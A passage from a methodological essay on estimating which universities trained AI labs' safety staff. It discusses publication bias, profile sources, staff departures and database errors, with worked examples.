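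One reader also suspected that fellowships, which take mentors from other institutions, made universities seem more central than they were. The students agreed this might be partly true, given how fellows list their affiliations, and said they would check how common it was.

For someone compiling a roster, choosing papers from a canon is a more serious problem than the size of the corpus. Famous papers tend to have well-established authors, and many of the people listed on those from 2015 or 2018 have since changed jobs. Adding every fellowship paper would help less than the readers' figures suggest, because most of the new names would be fellows, not lab staff. The lab employees would mostly be mentors, some of whom an estimator would already have.

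A reasonable search starts with all of a lab's research pages and adds preprints from the past two years that have at least one author at the lab. A classifier can sort the results if a person checks the doubtful ones. Whoever makes the estimate should also keep the rejected papers, so that someone with a broader definition of safety can add them back.

### What labs leave unpublished

A lab may seem to have few safety papers because the search missed some. For *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, Lennart Finke collected 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 papers from DeepMind's publications index, and had one of Google's Gemini models classify each by its title. The share about safety fell steadily at Anthropic. A reader pointed out that many of Anthropic's safety posts appear only on a separate alignment blog, which Finke's program had not read, and Finke agreed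 to prepare a second version. The missing posts could account for part of the decline, and anyone who took names from the same pages would miss the staff who write only for the alignment blog.

Another commenter on *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* argued that public output can't show how a lab divides its effort, because labs publish little of their work on frontier language models, while DeepMind freely publishes its research in other sciences. A better search for papers would not solve this problem. Finke had expected successful results to appear after a delay of about six months. The reply was that labs rarely share research that makes frontier models more capable, though many still publish commercially useful safety work.

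This secrecy has been growing for some time. In February 2024, Semafor's *Tech companies go dark about AI advances* reported that leading AI companies were asking employees to keep their achievements secret and, in some cases, to stop publishing papers. The most extensive figures come from a July 2026 preprint by Stanford's John Ioannidis, who studies research practices, and his colleagues. They examined 317 AI companies that had been privately owned and worth more than $1 billion at some point between 1998 and 2025.

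Celina Zhao reported on the preprint for *Science*, in an article that the blog post *Science is a cooperative enterprise spanning the generations* (2026) reproduces at length. The team found 2,077 papers and preprints with a first or last author from one of the companies. More than half of the companies had none. OpenAI received nearly 40% of all citations, yet only eight of its roughly 4,500 employees had written five or more of the qualifying papers. The count excluded blog posts and technical reports, which many AI companies now use instead of journals.

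Accounts of the preprint differ on which authors counted. 许 (2026), in *超半数AI初创企业从未发表研究论文*, a China Science Daily article, gives the rule as first or corresponding author instead of first or last. Both rules select the same people on many papers, but the preprint itself is the better source for anyone applying the rule to a roster.

Readers can infer little about safety staff from the figure of eight in 4,500. Most of OpenAI's employees work in sales, product engineering and other jobs that don't normally lead to papers, and a researcher with four qualifying papers would not be among the eight. Google DeepMind belongs to a publicly traded company, so the study's definition excludes it. The study also excludes web publications. *Scaling Monosemanticity* was on Anthropic's website for two years before it reached a preprint server, and a search of journals and preprints during that time would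 have missed all 26 authors.

Corporate transparency scores fell over the same period, but they measure something else. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* gave companies an average of 40 points out of 100, down from 58 the year before. In Stanford's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* (2025), the researchers explained that they had changed the criteria and added four companies, all of which scored in the bottom half. The two averages are therefore not strictly comparable, although some companies in both editions scored much lower in 2025, including Meta, which fell from 60 to 31.

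The index covers what companies disclose about their models, such as training data and steps to reduce risk, but not how freely employees may publish. Its clearest connection to a roster is through technical reports, because when a report is late or missing, the names of its contributors are too. Stanford noted that Meta released no technical report for Llama 4 and that Google released its report for Gemini 2.5 significantly late.

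These studies show that AI companies publish a small part of their work and that many have become less open about their models, but not which safety employees are missing from the papers. Evidence about individuals is thinner and partly second-hand. Finke wrote that safety researchers Finke knew at DeepMind seemed to have more trouble getting permission to publish. The DeepMind group working on debate had not yet published its current experiments in July 2026. However, if the comment that labs are fairly willing to publish useful safety work is right, safety staff would be more visible than most of their colleagues. This evidence isn't enough to estimate how many safety staff never appear in a paper.

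### How missing staff distort a university's share

Missing names bias the result only when graduates of one university are more likely to appear on papers than everyone else. If half of the staff from every university appear, each university's share of the names will be about right.

Let *p* be the university's true share of the safety staff. Let *a* be the chance that one of its graduates on the staff appears in the papers, and *b* the chance that any other member of the staff does. The share that an estimator should expect to see is approximately

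observed share = *p·a* / (*p·a* + (1 − *p*)·*b*)

The fraction divides the university's visible graduates by all visible staff. Suppose a lab has 100 safety staff, 30 of whom trained at one university, so *p* is 30%. If *a* is 80%, 24 of the 30 appear in papers. If *b* is 50%, 35 of the other 70 do too. The estimated share is then 24 of 59, or 41%, instead of 30%.

Only the ratio of *a* to *b* affects the expected share. With chances of 8% and 5%, the search would find about six people instead of 59, but the expected share would still be about 41%. Finding more papers therefore doesn't remove the bias unless the new papers make the missing groups more visible relative to the rest. The table gives the share an estimator would see for different ratios.

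| *a* ÷ *b* | True share 5% | True share 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3% | 18% |
| 1 | 5% | 30% |
| 1.6 | 8% | 41% |
| 2 | 10% | 46% |
| 3 | 14% | 56% |

When a university's true share of the staff is small, the bias multiplies it by nearly the full ratio. At a ratio of 2, a 5% share appears almost twice as large as it is, while a 30% share appears about one and a half times as large. The bias can therefore easily change the ranking of universities with small shares.

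#### Who is likely to be missing

Engineers who turn research into working safeguards are among the most likely to be missing. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) developed detectors that need little computation and read a model's internal activity to spot requests for help with cyberattacks. Google DeepMind has since put detectors of this kind into the public versions of Gemini. The paper has seven authors, but its acknowledgments thank many more staff who helped put the work into production. Lindsey's single-author paper also thanks many colleagues. The estimator can record these people as leads, but acknowledgments often don't give an employer or role.

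Collecting names from papers probably misses more engineers at some labs than at others. Anthropic's engineers may be easier to find than DeepMind's, since Anthropic says all its papers have engineers as authors.

Recent hires are harder to find because papers take time. Templeton and colleagues published eight months after the same team's earlier study of a much smaller model, so someone who joined just after that study might have worked on the project for nearly eight months before appearing as an author. Any papers a new employee publishes in the meantime may come from their doctorate and list their old university, so a search for the lab's name would miss those papers.

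A roster built from papers may miss people whose work is sensitive. Delaney and colleagues noted that interpretability research is fairly safe to publish, whereas some research on robustness, which includes making models resistant to attack, could help attackers. In their review, 24% of the papers were about interpretability and 13% about robustness. The labs may have had more people working on interpretability, but the difference in what is safe to publish would also produce such a gap. Delaney and colleagues also found no papers on controlling models that might be misaligned. A roster built from those papers would omit anyone at the three labs who worked only on that topic before August 2024.

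#### Why the direction differs between universities

Papers can overstate or understate a university's share of a lab's safety staff, depending on what its graduates do at the lab. They may often overstate the share of famous research universities, whose doctoral graduates go into research jobs and publish. Suppose 80% of a lab's safety researchers appear in papers but only 30% of its safety engineers do, and one university trained 30% of the safety staff. If half of the staff from other universities are researchers, 55% of those staff will appear. If nine in ten of the university's graduates at the lab are researchers, 75% of them will appear, and the university's share will look like 37%. If only two in ten are researchers, 40% will appear, and its share will look like 24%.

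Berkeley might supply a lab with both doctoral researchers who publish often and software engineers who joined after a first degree and have never written a paper. Papers would probably overstate Berkeley's share of all staff under the completed-doctorate rule, and might understate it under the first-degree rule. A university that has only recently begun to teach AI safety could also look less important than it is, because its graduates would mostly be new hires with few papers.

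Counting only people with doctorates can remove one part of this bias. Suppose half of a lab's 100 safety staff have doctorates, and 80% of those with a doctorate and 40% of those without appear as authors on papers. The papers then list 40 doctorate holders and 20 others. A university that trained ten of the 50 doctorate holders has a true share of 10% of all staff, but appears to have eight of 60, or 13%. Among doctorate holders only, its apparent share is eight of 40, or 20%, which matches its true share of ten of 50. The remaining bias comes from differences among people with doctorates, such as whether they work on interpretability or on confidential safeguards.

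The direction of the bias therefore has to be tested for each university. One way is to take staff names from a source that doesn't depend on publishing, such as team announcements, find out where those people studied, and count how many also appear in papers. That gives estimates of *a* and *b* for a later correction.

The test is less conclusive with small numbers. If eight of a university's ten graduates appear in papers and 20 of 40 other staff do, the estimates are 80% and 50%, as in the first example. But with ten graduates, the 95% confidence interval for *a* runs from about 44% to 97%. The university's graduates could be much more likely than other staff to appear in papers, or slightly less likely, so a careful estimator would report the 41% as probably, but not certainly, biased upward.

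## Using team announcements and public profiles

Papers rarely show where an author studied, and they omit staff whose work isn't published. Team announcements and public profiles can help with both problems. Their main weakness is that they can be out of date, because people seldom update them.

### What each source proves

A lab's team announcement, such as Anthropic's for its Safeguards Research Team, is good evidence that the people it names were on the team at the time. But these announcements rarely mention degrees, and labs have little reason to update them when someone leaves.

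A new hire's own announcement often describes the job in more detail. *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025), posted in November 2025, gives Joe Carlsmith's last day at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, and a start at Anthropic in the middle of that month. The new job was to help design Claude's character and the "constitution", or specification, for its behaviour. Whether that counts as safety work depends on the membership rule. Carlsmith posted this before starting, so it is evidence of a firm plan, and the estimator needs a later source to confirm the move. The post helps much less with education, because it mentions Carlsmith's time as a graduate student in philosophy but names no university in the part about the career move.

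A personal site is usually the best profile for finding a researcher's education, because many researchers post a CV there with degrees, years and sometimes an adviser. A LinkedIn page normally lists jobs and degrees, but users enter these themselves and nobody has to verify them.

Several large machine learning conferences run peer review on the website OpenReview. Researchers keep a profile there with their past and present positions, which helps organisers avoid sending a paper to the author's colleagues. *OpenReview Should be Protected and Leveraged as a Community Asset for Research* (Sun, Shen and van der Schaar, 2025) reports that one of these conferences, ICLR, grew from about 1,500 authors in 2017 to 38,500 in 2025. Many recent authors in the field will therefore have a profile, but an engineer who has never submitted a paper probably won't.

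An OpenReview profile can give exact dates without showing whether someone finished a degree. LLMpeople, the anonymous directory with the faulty Australian National University page, quotes the profile of OpenAI researcher Sandhini Agarwal, which lists "2020–present" for OpenAI and 2015 to 2019 for undergraduate study at Stanford. The Stanford entry shows that Agarwal was a student there, which is slightly weaker than showing a degree. The difference would matter more for a doctoral student who might have dropped out. "Present" means only that the job was current when Agarwal last edited the profile.

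### Which source to believe

The estimator should rank sources separately for education and for current role, because a source can be out of date about someone's job and still be right about their degree. For example, a ten-year-old CV can still be excellent evidence of a doctorate.

| Rank | Where someone studied | What someone does now |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dissertation or the university's own degree record | Dated statement by the lab or the person, or a dated report from an established news outlet |
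| 2 | CV on a personal site | Paper or model report from the past six months (often for the employer only) |
| 3 | LinkedIn page | LinkedIn page or personal site with a recent update |
| 4 | OpenReview profile | OpenReview profile |
| 5 | Biography by a third party | Biography by a third party |

LinkedIn profiles rank above OpenReview for education because they usually list the degree. Third-party biographies rank last because their writers normally work from the other sources and add their own mistakes.

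If two sources conflict about a researcher's education, the estimator should first check that both describe the same person. If a LinkedIn page lists a Stanford doctorate but a dissertation under the same name is from Berkeley, they may well belong to two people. If both sources do describe the same person, the estimator should use the higher-ranked one, regardless of date.

To determine someone's current role, the estimator should use the most recent dated evidence and consider source rank only when sources date from about the same time. A reliable report that someone has left overrides any older profile that still lists the job as current. If the sources still conflict, the estimator can enter "unclear" and calculate the university's share with and without that person.

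People who track graduates' careers use similar routines. *Development and assessment of a sustainable PhD internship program*, a study of life science students and postdocs at the University of North Carolina, used two sources to confirm each person's title and employer whenever possible. The two sources have to be independent, because a directory entry copied from LinkedIn doesn't corroborate the LinkedIn page.

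*The 10,000 PhDs project at the University of Toronto* looked for graduates in a fixed order, starting with a web search for the person's full name, degree and field, then checking the affiliations on their papers, and finally trying the website of their supervisor or department. Someone tracing lab staff back to where they trained can follow the same steps, with the lab's name in place of the degree. This is harder because a lab roster may give only a name and an employer, while the Toronto team started with registry records that included each graduate's thesis title and supervisor.

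### How many researchers have a profile

Researchers have measured LinkedIn coverage in several groups, but none closely resembles the staff of a frontier lab. *Beyond citations* (2012) looked up 57 conference presenters and found that 70% had a LinkedIn account. About 84% had their own page on an institution's website, but only 11% had a personal homepage. *Los perfiles de investigación y su implantación* (2020) covered 1,081 researchers at the Public University of Navarre in Spain and found that only half were on LinkedIn.

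LinkedIn coverage at Navarre also differed by subject, at 58% of researchers in electrical and electronic engineering but 44% in statistics, computing and mathematics. If lab staff used LinkedIn at the same rates, a roster that relied on it for education would overstate the shares of universities that train electrical engineers. In the most extreme case, all of one university's graduates at a lab would be electrical engineers and everyone else would come from computing. That university's true share of 30% would then appear as 36% among the people whose education the estimator had found.

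Studies of people who recently finished their training have had more success. *Early Career Outcomes of Embedded Research Fellows* followed 87 former postdoctoral fellows in health research and used LinkedIn for 79 of them, or 91%. That figure is slightly high because the study had already excluded four fellows whose employment it couldn't establish. *From goal to outcome* combined LinkedIn with publication databases and institutional websites, and found career outcomes for 95% of biomedical PhD graduates from more than two decades. When one team member couldn't find a graduate, two others tried. An estimator should have a second person repeat failed searches before recording anyone as unknown, since this takes little effort.

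Lab staff are probably easier to find on LinkedIn than Spanish academics, since people who work in industry have more use for it, but their profiles may not list a degree. *Time Travel on Professional Profiles* (Bloom, Moore and colleagues, 2026) covers 29.4 million American LinkedIn profiles and has no education level for 8.3 million of them, or 28%. These figures already exclude profiles with fewer than 100 connections, which were dropped to reduce the number of fake and inactive accounts. Some of the people whose education level is missing may never have gone to college, and others left it out. A researcher with a doctorate has more reason than most to include it, so the rate at a lab may be well below 28%.

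There is less evidence on whether profiles are accurate. *Professional qualifications of medical affairs pharmaceutical physicians and other internal stakeholders*, a study of drug company staff, cites earlier research in which LinkedIn was an accurate source for qualifications and more reliable than résumés, possibly because colleagues can see false claims on a public page. But the study did not check its own profiles against university records and assumed that most were accurate enough.

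People Data Labs' *Headcount Methodology* is much more pessimistic about LinkedIn profiles. The company's internal analysis found that only 10% to 20% of the site's more than one billion profiles had complete and up-to-date employment information. People Data Labs sells workforce data, so it has an interest in making the raw profiles look bad. Many of the profiles also belong to people who rarely use the site, so the figure is weak evidence about AI researchers' profiles.

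Personal sites go out of date too. *The misleading narrative of the canonical faculty productivity trajectory* (2016) required complete CVs for about a tenth of a group of 1,091 computer science academics. If the researchers couldn't find someone's CV, or it was last updated before 2011, they drew another name. Most of the failures came from out-of-date CVs. Replacing people was reasonable there, but it would be a mistake on a safety roster, because if graduates of one university kept better websites, they would gradually replace everyone else.

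### Where profiles mislead

Job titles often don't help identify who works on safety. LLMpeople's biography describes Khaled Saab as a "Member of Technical Staff" at OpenAI who works on biomedical AI. Google DeepMind used the same title when it advertised jobs on its safety team, and Anthropic used a similar one for Holden Karnofsky. Counting everyone with this title as safety staff would add many other researchers and engineers, while excluding them all would miss much of the safety team.

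The job description on a profile is more useful than the title. *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (2026) measured how much coding different jobs involved by having a Claude model read LinkedIn job descriptions without seeing the titles. One test automation engineer both programmed and designed heat exchangers for liquid nitrogen. A similar method could identify people who do safety work under a generic title, but only if they wrote a description.

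Searching LinkedIn for safety staff by keyword is likely to miss many of them. *How much technical talent is there?* (2026), which looked for machine learning researchers among consultants, tested different searches on 585 people, 153 of whom were true matches. The best keyword filter found 63 of the 153, with 45 false matches. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 found 90 with 11 false matches, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash found 109 with 74. Newer models may do better than these two from 2025, and consultants are harder to search than the staff of an AI lab. Even so, it is safer to start from names and look them up on LinkedIn. Legal limits on collecting profiles are a reason to look them up by hand rather than copy them in bulk.

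Profile entries for past jobs can also change. Bloom and colleagues compared monthly versions of the same LinkedIn pages and found that about one in five users had edited the title or description of a job they had already left. The rate was 20% among people with doctorates and nearly a third in the technology industry. The typical edit came more than four years after the job ended, and edits were most common around a change of employer. People also added AI terms to old jobs, so using 2026 profiles to count how many jobs in 2022 mentioned AI gave a figure about 30% too high.

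For a safety roster, retroactive profile edits affect the self-description rule most. Someone who worked on recommendation systems in 2021 might now call that work "AI safety", which would wrongly put them on the 2021 roster. Bloom and colleagues looked at job titles and descriptions, so their results don't show how often people rewrite their education. Saving a dated copy of each profile prevents later edits from changing the evidence.

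A professor who goes on leave to work at a lab often keeps a university page, which may not mention the lab. Boaz Barak taught a course on AI safety at Harvard and is on OpenAI's gpt-oss contributor list, so an estimator who stopped at a Harvard page could miss the connection to OpenAI. People can also hold two posts at once. LLMpeople's entry for David Steiner lists an adjunct position at Stanford's medical school and authorship of a Google report on medical AI, but doesn't identify his main employer. In such cases the estimator should record both connections and count the person as lab staff only if a dated source shows employment at the lab.

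### Four departures in early October 2026

A roster of OpenAI's safety staff from mid-September 2026 was out of date within three weeks. Tech Times UK published *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026) on 2 October. A week later, ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press story, confirmed that the company had fired Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* quotes a company statement from 9 October, which said it had parted ways with them "last week". These reports place the dismissals between about 28 September and 2 October.

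A fourth person, David Robinson, left OpenAI. His essay in *The Atlantic* came out on 3 October, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). Simon (2026) interviewed him for NPR a week later, in *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*. None of this coverage gives his last working day, so the roster should say "left by 3 October 2026".

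OpenAI said it dismissed the three researchers for breaking its rules on sensitive information, while Balesni said it fired them for putting safety ahead of the company's interests. Both sides agree that the three no longer work there, so the estimator doesn't need to decide who is right.

The news reports also describe these people's work, which can be hard to find out elsewhere. Korbak said the job included talking to METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. The researchers' letter described Balesni as working with other companies to keep advanced AI monitorable. Robinson had spent three and a half years at OpenAI and written the safety reports for 12 launches, but the gpt-oss model card listed Robinson without a role. An estimator could use the coverage to classify all four on a September roster, then remove them from the October one.

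Four departures can shift a university's share of a roster. Suppose one university trained five of the 40 people listed, or 12.5%. If four people leave and two of them are its graduates, its share falls to 3 of 36, or 8%. If none of the four are, its share rises to 5 of 36, or 14%.

Most people who leave a lab get no news coverage, so the estimator has to assume that some old entries are wrong. If a fraction *r* of the staff leaves each year, the chance that someone is still there *t* years after the last evidence is roughly

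chance of still being there = (1 − *r*)^*t*

If 20% of researchers leave each year, someone last confirmed at the lab six months ago has about an 89% chance of still being there, and someone last confirmed 18 months ago has about a 72% chance. The estimator should therefore recheck every name within a week or two of the date of the count.

### Following a fixed group

One way to study departures is to choose a group at one date and find out later where everyone went. Sheehan and Zhuang (2025) did this for the Carnegie Endowment, an American research institute, in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* They started with a 2020 study of 675 researchers with papers accepted at NeurIPS 2019, a major AI conference. The study recorded where each researcher earned a first degree, attended graduate school and worked in 2019. Exactly 100 worked at American institutions and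 had first degrees from China, the study's rough proxy for Chinese origin.

Six years later, 87 of the 100 were still at American institutions, ten had gone to Chinese companies or universities, and three had gone to institutions in other countries. All 100 were accounted for, including those who had moved abroad. A 2025 search for researchers of Chinese origin at American institutions would have found many of the 87 but none of the other 13, so it could not have shown how many had left.

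The 87% is the share who stayed in the same country, and the share who stayed with the same employer was probably much lower. Of the 87, 41 worked for companies by late 2025, 40 were professors, and six were finishing doctorates or in postdocs. Many had moved from universities to companies since 2019. Anyone who treated the affiliations on the 2019 papers as current would have placed these people in the right country but at the wrong institution.

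A fixed group also contains no newcomers. The Paulson Institute, which published the original study, repeated it with authors from NeurIPS 2022 and found that researchers of Chinese origin had risen from 29% of the sample to nearly half. The share working at American institutions had fallen from 59% to 42%, while the share at Chinese institutions had risen from 11% to 28%. Sheehan and Zhuang took this as a sign that more Chinese researchers were staying in China instead of coming to the United States. Following the original 100 could not have shown this, because all of them had already arrived by 2019.

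At a fast-growing lab, new hires can change a university's share of the staff more than departures do. Suppose a lab had 50 safety staff in January 2025, ten of them (20%) from one university. Two years later, 40 of the 50 are still there, including nine from that university, so its share of the original group has risen slightly to 23%. But the lab has also hired 60 new people, only three of them from the university, so its share of the current staff is 12 of 100, or 12%. The university's graduates have mostly stayed, but they now make up a much smaller part of the team. An estimator can track both retention and hiring by keeping the original group and adding each year's new hires as a separate one.

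### The rankings of OpenAI's employees

Two published rankings are related to this question, but neither shows where safety staff trained. One, from a Business Insider article that Briefly summarises, is a chart of where OpenAI's employees went to school. Stanford was far ahead, followed by Berkeley, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and Carnegie Mellon. The data came from workforce.ai, which tracks online professional profiles, and the article described the chart as "not a full picture" of the workforce.

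The other ranking uses data from Harmonic. *OpenAI talent pipelines flow from universities* (Sánchez Baquedano, 2025) lists a top ten of only American universities, led by Stanford and the University of California. The article describes those counted as workers who develop models such as GPT-5, but it doesn't explain how Harmonic separated them from other employees.

The two rankings may use different units. The University of California has ten campuses, and the workforce.ai chart lists Berkeley and Los Angeles separately, whereas Sánchez Baquedano refers to the university as a whole. If a company had 100 people from Stanford, 70 from Berkeley and 35 from Los Angeles, Stanford would lead a ranking of campuses, but combining just those two campuses would put the University of California first with 105.

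Neither account specifies which degree counts, which could affect which countries appear. Claire Cui, a senior researcher at Google, has a first degree from Tsinghua University in Beijing and a doctorate from Stanford. Tsinghua would get credit for her only if the ranking included first degrees. In the NeurIPS 2019 sample, only 31% of researchers at American institutions had earned their first degree in the United States, and 27% had earned theirs in China. An all-American top ten would therefore be less surprising if Harmonic had counted the highest degree.

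The bigger problem is that safety staff are too small a part of OpenAI to affect a ranking of the universities where all its employees studied. Suppose 450 of its roughly 4,500 employees, or 10%, studied at Stanford, and 200 employees work on safety. The 450 could include all of the safety staff or none of them, and Stanford's place in the ranking would be the same. At most, an estimator can use such rankings to decide which universities' records to search first, and still has to search the others just as thoroughly.

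### LLMpeople's labels and biographies

LLMpeople comes closer to what an estimator needs because it lists individuals by name, with a short biography and often a university. Each entry also has a company label, which is easy to mistake for the person's employer. For example, Jacob Steinhardt is labeled Anthropic, but according to the entry's biography, Steinhardt is a professor at Berkeley who runs the nonprofit lab Transluce and co-wrote one of Anthropic's interpretability studies.

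| Person | Label | Employer in the biography |
|---|---|---|
| Jacob Steinhardt | Anthropic | Berkeley and Transluce |
| Anna Goldie | Anthropic | Ricursive Intelligence |
| Khaled Saab | Google Gemini | OpenAI |
| Sang Michael Xie | NVIDIA | OpenAI |
| Kelvin Guu | Cohere | Google DeepMind |

The directory's labels seem to show which company's report credited the person, and the directory describes its approach as "reports as evidence, organizations as context". Most of the labels may be correct in that sense, but they are a poor guide to current employers. On one list, made up largely of people with Stanford ties, 22 entries have OpenAI, Anthropic or Google Gemini in the label, but six of those people are somewhere else according to their biographies.

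Using the labels would put Goldie and Steinhardt on Anthropic's roster and leave Saab and Xie off OpenAI's, so the effect would go beyond adding a few people who have left. All four would still need checking for a safety role, since Saab works on biomedicine and Xie on training data.

Tom Henighan appears twice in the directory, once under Anthropic and once under OpenAI. Both biographies place Henighan at Anthropic, working on interpretability. One mentions a Stanford doctorate in physics, while the other mentions only that Henighan studied physics there after a first degree at Ohio State University. A program that counted entries would count two people from Stanford, one at each lab. If it also required the word "PhD", it might accept one entry and reject the other. Yang Song is labeled with both OpenAI and the Chinese company Alibaba, but the biography mentions only OpenAI and Meta. The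 directory may have merged two people with the same name.

The biographies can also be out of date. Carlos Riquelme's, taken from a personal website, lists Riquelme at Google Brain, a research group that Google merged into Google DeepMind in 2023.

The school pages mix several kinds of academic origin. LLMpeople's *University of Cambridge* page lists only six people, so it clearly misses many graduates of a university that size. Adrià Garriga-Alonso has a Cambridge doctorate from 2020 and works on AI safety at Google DeepMind, according to the biography. Raphael Ho of OpenAI did "PhD study" at Cambridge, which leaves open whether Ho finished. A third person is still a doctoral student there. The other three biographies, including that of a doctoral student at Princeton, don't mention Cambridge.

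This page could add six people to Cambridge's count if the rule includes anyone with some tie to the university, or one if it requires a confirmed doctorate. Only Garriga-Alonso's biography mentions AI safety. An estimator could add Garriga-Alonso to the list of names to check, then look for the Cambridge dissertation and a recent, dated source for the job at DeepMind.

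## Tracing careers through publication databases

A researcher with no CV or biography online may still have early papers that list a university affiliation. Publication databases gather those papers, and a script can look up hundreds of people in minutes. But databases mix up people who share a name, so some of the career histories will be wrong.

### From printed names to a career history

OpenAlex, the free database that Strauss and colleagues searched for companies' safety papers, makes two matches for each name on a paper. One, called name disambiguation, links the name to a person. OpenAlex's *Disambiguation* lists the six signals OpenAlex uses for this: similar names, shared co-authors, institutions, topics, citation patterns, and ORCID, an ID number that researchers can register and give to publishers.

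The other match links the printed affiliation to an institution, so that "MIT" and "Massachusetts Institute of Technology" count as the same place. According to OpenAlex's *Raw affiliation strings*, the software in use since 28 September 2026 identifies exactly the right institutions for 89% of a random sample, up from 73% for the previous version, so older data is worth downloading again.

The result is an author profile, which is essentially a set of papers. OpenAlex's *Authors Overview* explains that the database computes almost everything else on the profile, including the list of institutions, from those papers. One paper assigned to the wrong person can therefore add a university to someone's history.

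To get a career from a profile, a script sorts the papers by year and combines consecutive papers from the same place. Suppose a researcher's papers look like this:

| Year of publication | Printed affiliation |
|---|---|
| 2016, 2018 | Peking University |
| 2019, 2021 | Carnegie Mellon University |
| 2022 | Google |
| 2023 | Carnegie Mellon University |
| 2025 | OpenAI |

The script would report a move from Peking to Carnegie Mellon, then to Google, back to Carnegie Mellon, and finally to OpenAI. The year at Google was probably an internship during a doctorate, but the script can't distinguish an internship from a job. The dates are also approximate because of publication delays.

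Two fields in OpenAlex's author profiles can mislead an estimator. The list of institutions covers only about the last ten years, so it may omit the doctoral university of someone who graduated in 2013. Building the list from all the person's papers is safer. The "last known institution" comes from the most recent paper, so someone who left Berkeley for Anthropic in 2023 and has published nothing since will still appear at Berkeley. A newer paper might not help either, since Strauss and colleagues found no Anthropic papers in the database. OpenAlex is therefore more useful for finding where known lab staff used to be than for identifying a lab's staff.

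### An affiliation is not a degree

The university listed on a paper may have employed the author without having trained them. The database may also contain no evidence of a degree, because most people publish nothing during a first degree or a taught master's.

Writers who use affiliation data easily slip into describing it as education. *Policy Implications of DeepSeek AI’s Talent Base* (2025), a brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), says it covers the "educational backgrounds" of more than 200 researchers at the Chinese lab DeepSeek. It also reports that more than half never left China for schooling or work. Both statements are based on affiliations from OpenAlex, so a researcher who took a master's degree in London without writing a paper there would count as never having left.

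Affiliation histories fit the last-university rule best, because they often show where someone was just before joining a lab. They supply only a lead for the completed-doctorate rule. Several years of papers from one university at the start of a career suggest a doctorate there, and the estimator can then look for the dissertation.

### Moves from universities to companies

Researchers used affiliation histories to study AI careers well before the DeepSeek study. In *The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)*, Jurowetzki, Hain and colleagues (2021) examined how many academics were leaving for industry and which ones. They collected 786,118 AI papers published between 2000 and 2020 from Microsoft Academic Graph, a database part of which OpenAlex later took over. They built an affiliation history for each author and sorted the 10,381 institutions into industry and non-industry, using a list of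 terms typical of universities and government agencies. They counted a change from one type to the other as a move.

"The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)" found a growing net flow of researchers from academia into industry, particularly from elite universities to companies such as Google, Microsoft and Facebook. Researchers in deep learning and those with more influential papers were more likely to move.

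Jurowetzki and colleagues found what seemed to be 1,165,913 authors, a number they considered implausibly high. Only about a quarter had more than one paper, possibly because the database had split some people into several author records. They therefore based most of the analysis on researchers whose work they could follow for five years. This filter made sense for a study of career moves, but applied to a roster of safety researchers, it would remove recent graduates and engineers with a single paper.

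Database errors also affected their question less than they would affect one about where researchers trained. If the database confuses Stanford with Berkeley, a researcher's later move to Google still counts as a move from a university to a company, but both universities' shares of a lab's staff would be wrong.

### DeepSeek's author pool

The closest published example of what a safety roster needs is *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (Zegart and Johnston, 2025), from the Hoover Institution, a research institute at Stanford. Zegart and Johnston looked up everyone credited on DeepSeek's first five papers. Their June 2026 update, also from Hoover, added two more papers.

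| | 2025 study | 2026 update |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 5 | 7 |
| Authors | 223 | 356 |
| Authors with known affiliations | 201 | 271 |
| Only Chinese institutions | 111 (55%) | 145 (54%) |
| Any American institution | 49 (24%) | 80 (30%) |

The percentages leave out everyone without a known affiliation, who made up 10% of the authors in 2025 and 24% in 2026. In 2025 some had no profile, and ten had a profile but no institution. Those ten averaged 4.4 publications, compared with 61 across all the profiles, so Zegart and Johnston concluded that they were probably junior. Omitting ten junior people could hardly change the 2025 result, but similar omissions would matter more at a lab with many new graduates.

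#### Roles and mismatched lists

Some of the 223 were not researchers in the usual sense. DeepSeek's first paper had 86 authors and separately listed 53 contributors from its business, compliance, data annotation and design teams. Forty of those 53 became authors of later papers, so the study included them. In the report on DeepSeek's V3 model, 47 of 197 authors worked only in data annotation or in business and compliance. Zegart and Johnston recorded these roles but calculated the career results for the whole pool.

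The labels also changed from paper to paper. Some papers grouped people by team, while others used "core contributors" and "contributors", which, like the similar labels in Google's reports, don't help identify safety staff.

The author lists for DeepSeek's R1 paper differed between the PDF and the preprint server, with five people appearing only on the server and four only in the PDF. Zegart and Johnston included everyone on either list, which avoids dropping people because of a clerical error but may add someone whom DeepSeek had deliberately removed. They give the paper's author count as 200 in one place and 201 in another, but the PDF has 194 different names, and adding the five found only on the server gives 199.

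The total has a similar discrepancy. The study gives it as 223, but its breakdown by number of papers adds up to 222. The lower figure fits better with the 211 profiles, because the study reports that 11 authors had none. These differences barely affect the results, but they show why an estimator should keep the list of names as well as the totals.

#### The comparison with OpenAI

Zegart and Johnston also looked up the 265 people listed as authors on OpenAI's o1 system card. They wanted to test the popular idea that DeepSeek had succeeded with inexperienced staff, so they compared publications and citations, not universities. The "Key Team" in the table is the 31 people who contributed to all five DeepSeek papers. An h-index of 7 means someone has seven papers with at least seven citations each.

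| | All DeepSeek authors | DeepSeek Key Team | OpenAI o1 authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median publications | 24 | 51 | 16 |
| Average citations | 1,059 | 1,554 | 4,403 |
| Median citations | 249 | 501 | 338 |
| Median h-index | 7 | 10 | 6 |

They concluded that many of DeepSeek's central contributors had stronger academic records than their OpenAI counterparts. The figures only partly support this. The Key Team consists of people who stayed through five papers, while the OpenAI column includes everyone on one long list. When the two full lists are compared, DeepSeek's typical author has more publications but fewer citations. If the database also misattributed other people's papers to DeepSeek's authors more often than to OpenAI's, part of DeepSeek's lead in publications would be an artefact.

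### Merging two people and splitting one

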